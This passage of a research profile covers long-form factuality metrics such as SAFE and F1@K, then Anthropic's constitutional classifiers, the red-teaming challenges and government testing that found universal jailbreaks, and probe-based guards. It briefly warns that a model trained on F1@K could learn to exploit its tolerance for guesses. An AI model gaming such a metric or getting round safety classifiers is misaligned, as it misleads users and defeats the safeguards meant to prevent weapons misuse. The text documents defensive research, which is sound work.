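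precision P = S / (S + N), recall R = min(S / K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

The score is 0 if no fact is supported. Suppose an answer has 40 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones, and K is 64. Precision is 40/50 = 0.80, recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1@64 is (2 × 0.80 × 0.625)/(0.80 + 0.625), or about 0.70. The table compares this answer with a very short one and a longer, less accurate one, at the two values of K used for LongFact.

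| Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision | F1@64 | F1@178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 36 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The last answer contains 36 errors but scores higher than the one with 10 because of how F1@K is calculated. When S is no greater than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K), so adding a fact raises the expected score whenever the chance that it is supported exceeds half the current score. At a score of 0.70, a model gains on average by adding any claim that is more than 35% likely to be supported. This is a poor incentive for a user who wants to rely on every sentence. Further claims stop helping only once the answer has K supported facts.

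The choice of K also changes the results greatly. *HalluLens* (2025) gives LongFact figures in which GPT-4 Turbo has the highest scores at both settings, 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, which implies that it typically gave about 39 supported facts. Its lower score may only reflect shorter answers.

Accuracy falls as responses get longer, though less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They traced the drop mainly to the model running out of reliable knowledge. Early mistakes had little effect on later sentences. When they inserted an error in the first sentence of a biography, the precision of the remaining sentences stayed at about 91%.

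### Was SAFE "superhuman"?

The preprint described SAFE's performance as superhuman. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, and compared the description to calling "1985 chess software" superhuman. VentureBeat, which reported his objection, agreed that a comparison with expert fact-checkers would be necessary.

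The paper's numbers support the objection. Even if SAFE and the raters were right about every fact on which they agreed, the raters could have been right about at most 79% of the facts (the 72%, plus 24% of the remaining 28%). Raters who get at least a fifth of the facts wrong are a weak standard for comparison. The same calculation puts SAFE at 93% at most, though both estimates are rough because they depend on a sample of 100. In the April 2024 review that Wei co-wrote, Liu and colleagues describe the method more modestly, as reaching human-level accuracy at a much lower cost, and do not mention Marcus's criticism.

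A later comparison by Zhao and colleagues used better human judgments. Three people with full internet access checked 786 facts from biographies, and the team took the majority verdict as correct. The table shows how often each automatic method agreed with that verdict and what it cost per answer. BAFE, the team's own method, checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if that fails.

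| Method | Agreement | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

SAFE is clearly better than FActScore here, but it disagreed with the human majority on roughly one fact in six. It was also the slowest and most expensive of the three, although its steps can run in parallel. It cost less than using people, but automatic methods that cost even less have since appeared.

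Some of SAFE's errors come from its reliance on search. "Supported" means only that the model found backing in the results, which can be wrong or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues found that Google's short excerpts often lacked context and sometimes misled the model, and that the five searches returned many duplicates. Live search does allow a check against current information, as *HalluLens* points out. But the same answer can get a different score later, when the results have changed.

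The source used for checking may matter less for overall scores than for single facts. Huang and Chen replaced Google with a fixed copy of Wikipedia to save money. Their counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. They also used F1@K to train models, treating answers with an F1@100 above 0.75 as good examples. This makes the metric's tolerance for guesses more of a concern, because a model trained this way could learn to exploit it.

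The relevance check has also drawn criticism. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites the VeriScore team's objection that this step discards many verifiable claims. Zhao's group found no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined and dropped the step.

### How researchers measure factuality now

VeriScore has become a common choice. It keeps SAFE's basic design and F1@K, but extracts only claims that a search could confirm or refute. It uses the neighboring sentences as context during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge. SAFE is now used mostly as a baseline. For example, *ElementCheck* (2026) compares a new method with SAFE, VeriScore and two more recent checkers, one of which is designed to skip unnecessary searches.

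The choice of K remains a weak point. VeriScore sets it to the median number of facts that the tested models produce on a topic, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are tested. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that this median is a poor guide to how many facts a complete answer would have, and that recall can exceed 1. The cap in the formula keeps recall from exceeding 1 but does not make the median a better guide. The paper reports precision and the number of supported facts separately, and adds a rating for helpfulness so that a model cannot do well with true but irrelevant statements.

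Human labels are not fully reliable either. The checker in *DeepFact* (2026) disagreed with 15.4% of the 188 labels it examined from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and with 18% of 200 labels from Factcheck-Bench, which covers model-written answers. Some of these disagreements may be the checker's mistakes. But if even a few percent of the labels are wrong, a test against them cannot show which of two good checkers is better. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* notes that there is still no common test with a reliable measure for methods that train models to be more factual.

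## Anthropic: defenses against jailbreaks, since April 2024

Wei's main papers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have been about jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model give help that its safety measures should block. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests.

Anthropic worries most about people who would use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it may release a model with dangerous abilities of this kind only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company trains Claude to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks can get around that training.

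In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that universal jailbreaks pose the greatest risk. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need detailed, correct help with nearly all of them. Their simple model assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful attacker in their tests. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Someone with a universal jailbreak has much better odds, because a method that worked on one question will probably work on the next.

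### How constitutional classifiers work

Constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen what goes into a language model and what comes out. The team built them in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A model without safety training wrote questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
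3. Programs and models varied this synthetic data by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. The team also added harmless questions from contractors.
4. They fine-tuned one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

The list of allowed content keeps the classifiers from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry. The written rules also make the system easy to update, because the team can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data.

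The output classifier can stop an answer midway. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a threshold. During training, the estimate at token t is

pₜ = (1 − ω) sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where sₜ is the classifier's score at that token and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The second term, the highest score so far, matches how the system works in practice, since it cannot take back a decision to stop. But with that term alone, only the highest-scoring token would provide a training signal, which can make training unstable. The team therefore started with the separate scores and changed over gradually.

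The paper marks Wei and six of its many other authors as equal contributors, and his résumé groups the same seven at the head of the author list. The paper's contribution statement credits him with work on the synthetic data, an area he already knew from his sycophancy paper. It also lists him among those who led the training and analysis of the classifiers, and among the writers.

### Tests and a public challenge

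The team first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, a practice known as red teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give to count. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions, across several reports.

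The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. The team then built a version that used less computing power, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. This version targeted only chemical weapons. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

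The good results against human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. When the paper appeared, the human attackers had not targeted the improved version. Its low refusal rate also depended on its narrow subject. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered other weapons, the resulting system wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

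The starting figure of 86% was measured on unusually effective prompts, because the team had dropped those that failed even on a model without safety training. In a random sample of the human attackers' prompts, only about 14% succeeded against Claude without classifiers. The prototype's input classifier cut that to 2%, and the two classifiers together cut it to 0.5%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

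The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally respond to attacks as it noticed them. Participants in the prototype test put in a similar amount of effort, but none of them found a universal jailbreak. The instant grading may explain part of the difference in results, and the prototype's very high refusal rate may explain some of the rest.

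### Cheaper checks and government testing

After the paper came out, Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team led by Mrinank Sharma. Its nine other named members included Wei, Meg Tong and Alwin Peng. The team worked on resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and ways to monitor models for misuse and misaligned behavior. It worked closely with the larger Safeguards organization, which builds the systems that Anthropic deploys and maintains its user policies.

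One of the first problems they took up was the amount of computation guard models require. A guard model has to process the same text as the model it protects, so much of the work happens twice. In 2025 Cunningham, Peng, Wei (the third author) and colleagues tried to avoid this duplication in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

A language model turns text into activations, long lists of numbers computed at each layer. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score, in this case for how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the team's tests, probes did about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the guarded model's computation. Retraining only the last layer of a large model worked better, slightly outperforming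 a separate classifier that needed about 25%.

They also tried using two classifiers in sequence. A cheap one checks all the traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious, and a stronger one makes the final decision. The average cost is

C = C₁ + f × C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two checks and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. (Harmful traffic is rare enough to ignore.) As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the first check costs 1 unit and the second costs 20, and 5% of traffic goes on to the second. The average cost is then 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units, against 20 for running the strong check on everything. With the best first stages, the team estimated savings of more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, though some of their cost figures were only illustrative because the real ones were confidential.

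The saving creates a security risk, because the strong check never examines an attack that gets past the weak first one. The test data included real attacks, but people had designed them against other classifiers. According to the post, the new classifiers still needed testing by attackers trying to beat them specifically.

Meanwhile, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested several versions of the main classifier system, some before Anthropic released the models they guarded. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. One of these led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the one flaw. The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, such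 as details of the system's design, unguarded models to practice on and direct access to the classifiers' scores. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a well-informed attacker could do than of what a typical user could.

### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, describes a redesigned system. Hoagy Cunningham and Wei are the paper's equal first authors. Wei led the work on two of the system's three main parts, the exchange classifiers and the two-stage design, with substantial help from Zihan Wang and Peng. Cunningham led the method and evaluation work on the third part, the probes. Wei also helped supervise the project, along with Sharma and Ethan Perez.

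The first system classified questions and answers separately. Further testing showed that attackers could exploit this, because some answers look harmless without the question. An exchange classifier therefore evaluates the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training, but it was larger than the old output classifier, so the new arrangement took 50% more compute to run.

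The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the two-stage design therefore used 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. Compared with the exchange classifier, compute fell by a factor of 5.4, because the team had also moved to a newer and more efficient second-stage model. That change alone cut compute to about a third.

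In the final version, a probe replaced the first-stage classifier. In the paper's example using Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work on unfinished answers is difficult because a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, but the training data labels only the exchange as a whole. Ordinary training would push the probe to give those opening sentences a high score too. The team gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so the probe could give a harmless opening a low score without a large penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not block an answer. Both changes reduced the number of successful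 attacks.

Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so a combination does better than either alone. When the probe flags an exchange, the final system adds the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the first-generation design, which the team rebuilt for this comparison. A "serious jailbreak" got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

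| System | Cost | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computing. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, mainly because the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the newer second-stage model. That model would use about 50 on the table's scale if it checked everything, so checking 5.5% takes roughly 2.8, close to the reported 3.5. In a blog post on the new system, Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1% for Claude Opus 4. The first paper's 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which takes less computing to run, so comparing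 the two percentages somewhat exaggerates the improvement.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller when measured against the rebuilt first-generation system in the table. The final rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, is about a third lower than that system's and slightly higher than those of the two versions before it. Anthropic's post describes an 87% drop because it compares the final rate with the 0.38% from the first paper. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial in December 2025, in which the classifiers ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. It is an average over all users, and scientists may meet more refusals than most people because the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

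The evidence on security is encouraging but limited, because it rests on very few successful attacks. Attackers found 13 serious jailbreaks in the first-generation system and one in the final system, but they made fewer attempts on the final system. If the two systems were equally hard to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final one accounted for at most one of the 14 jailbreaks. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and the rewards between some rounds.

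Red teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But such tests can miss jailbreaks. According to a footnote about the two-stage version, participants in the reward program had found no jailbreak that gave fully detailed answers to all of the program's questions, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

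### Team changes and later work in 2026

Sharma announced his resignation on February 9, 2026, NDTV reported. A profile that draws on Wei's own website says Wei leads Anthropic's deployment robustness team. The personal website of Daniel Zhu, a researcher on that team, confirms that it exists but does not name its leader. An Anthropic job advertisement describes a "Robustness Team", possibly the same one, as part of both Alignment Science and the wider safeguards organization. This fits Wei's résumé, which lists his post under alignment science and safeguards research.

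*Constitutional Classifiers++* had noted that jailbreaks often make a model worse at the task, which gives some protection even when an attack succeeds. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), with Wei as last author, found that this effect shrinks as models improve. It also found that the strongest attacks, including one that gets past deployed classifiers, leave the best models' abilities almost intact.
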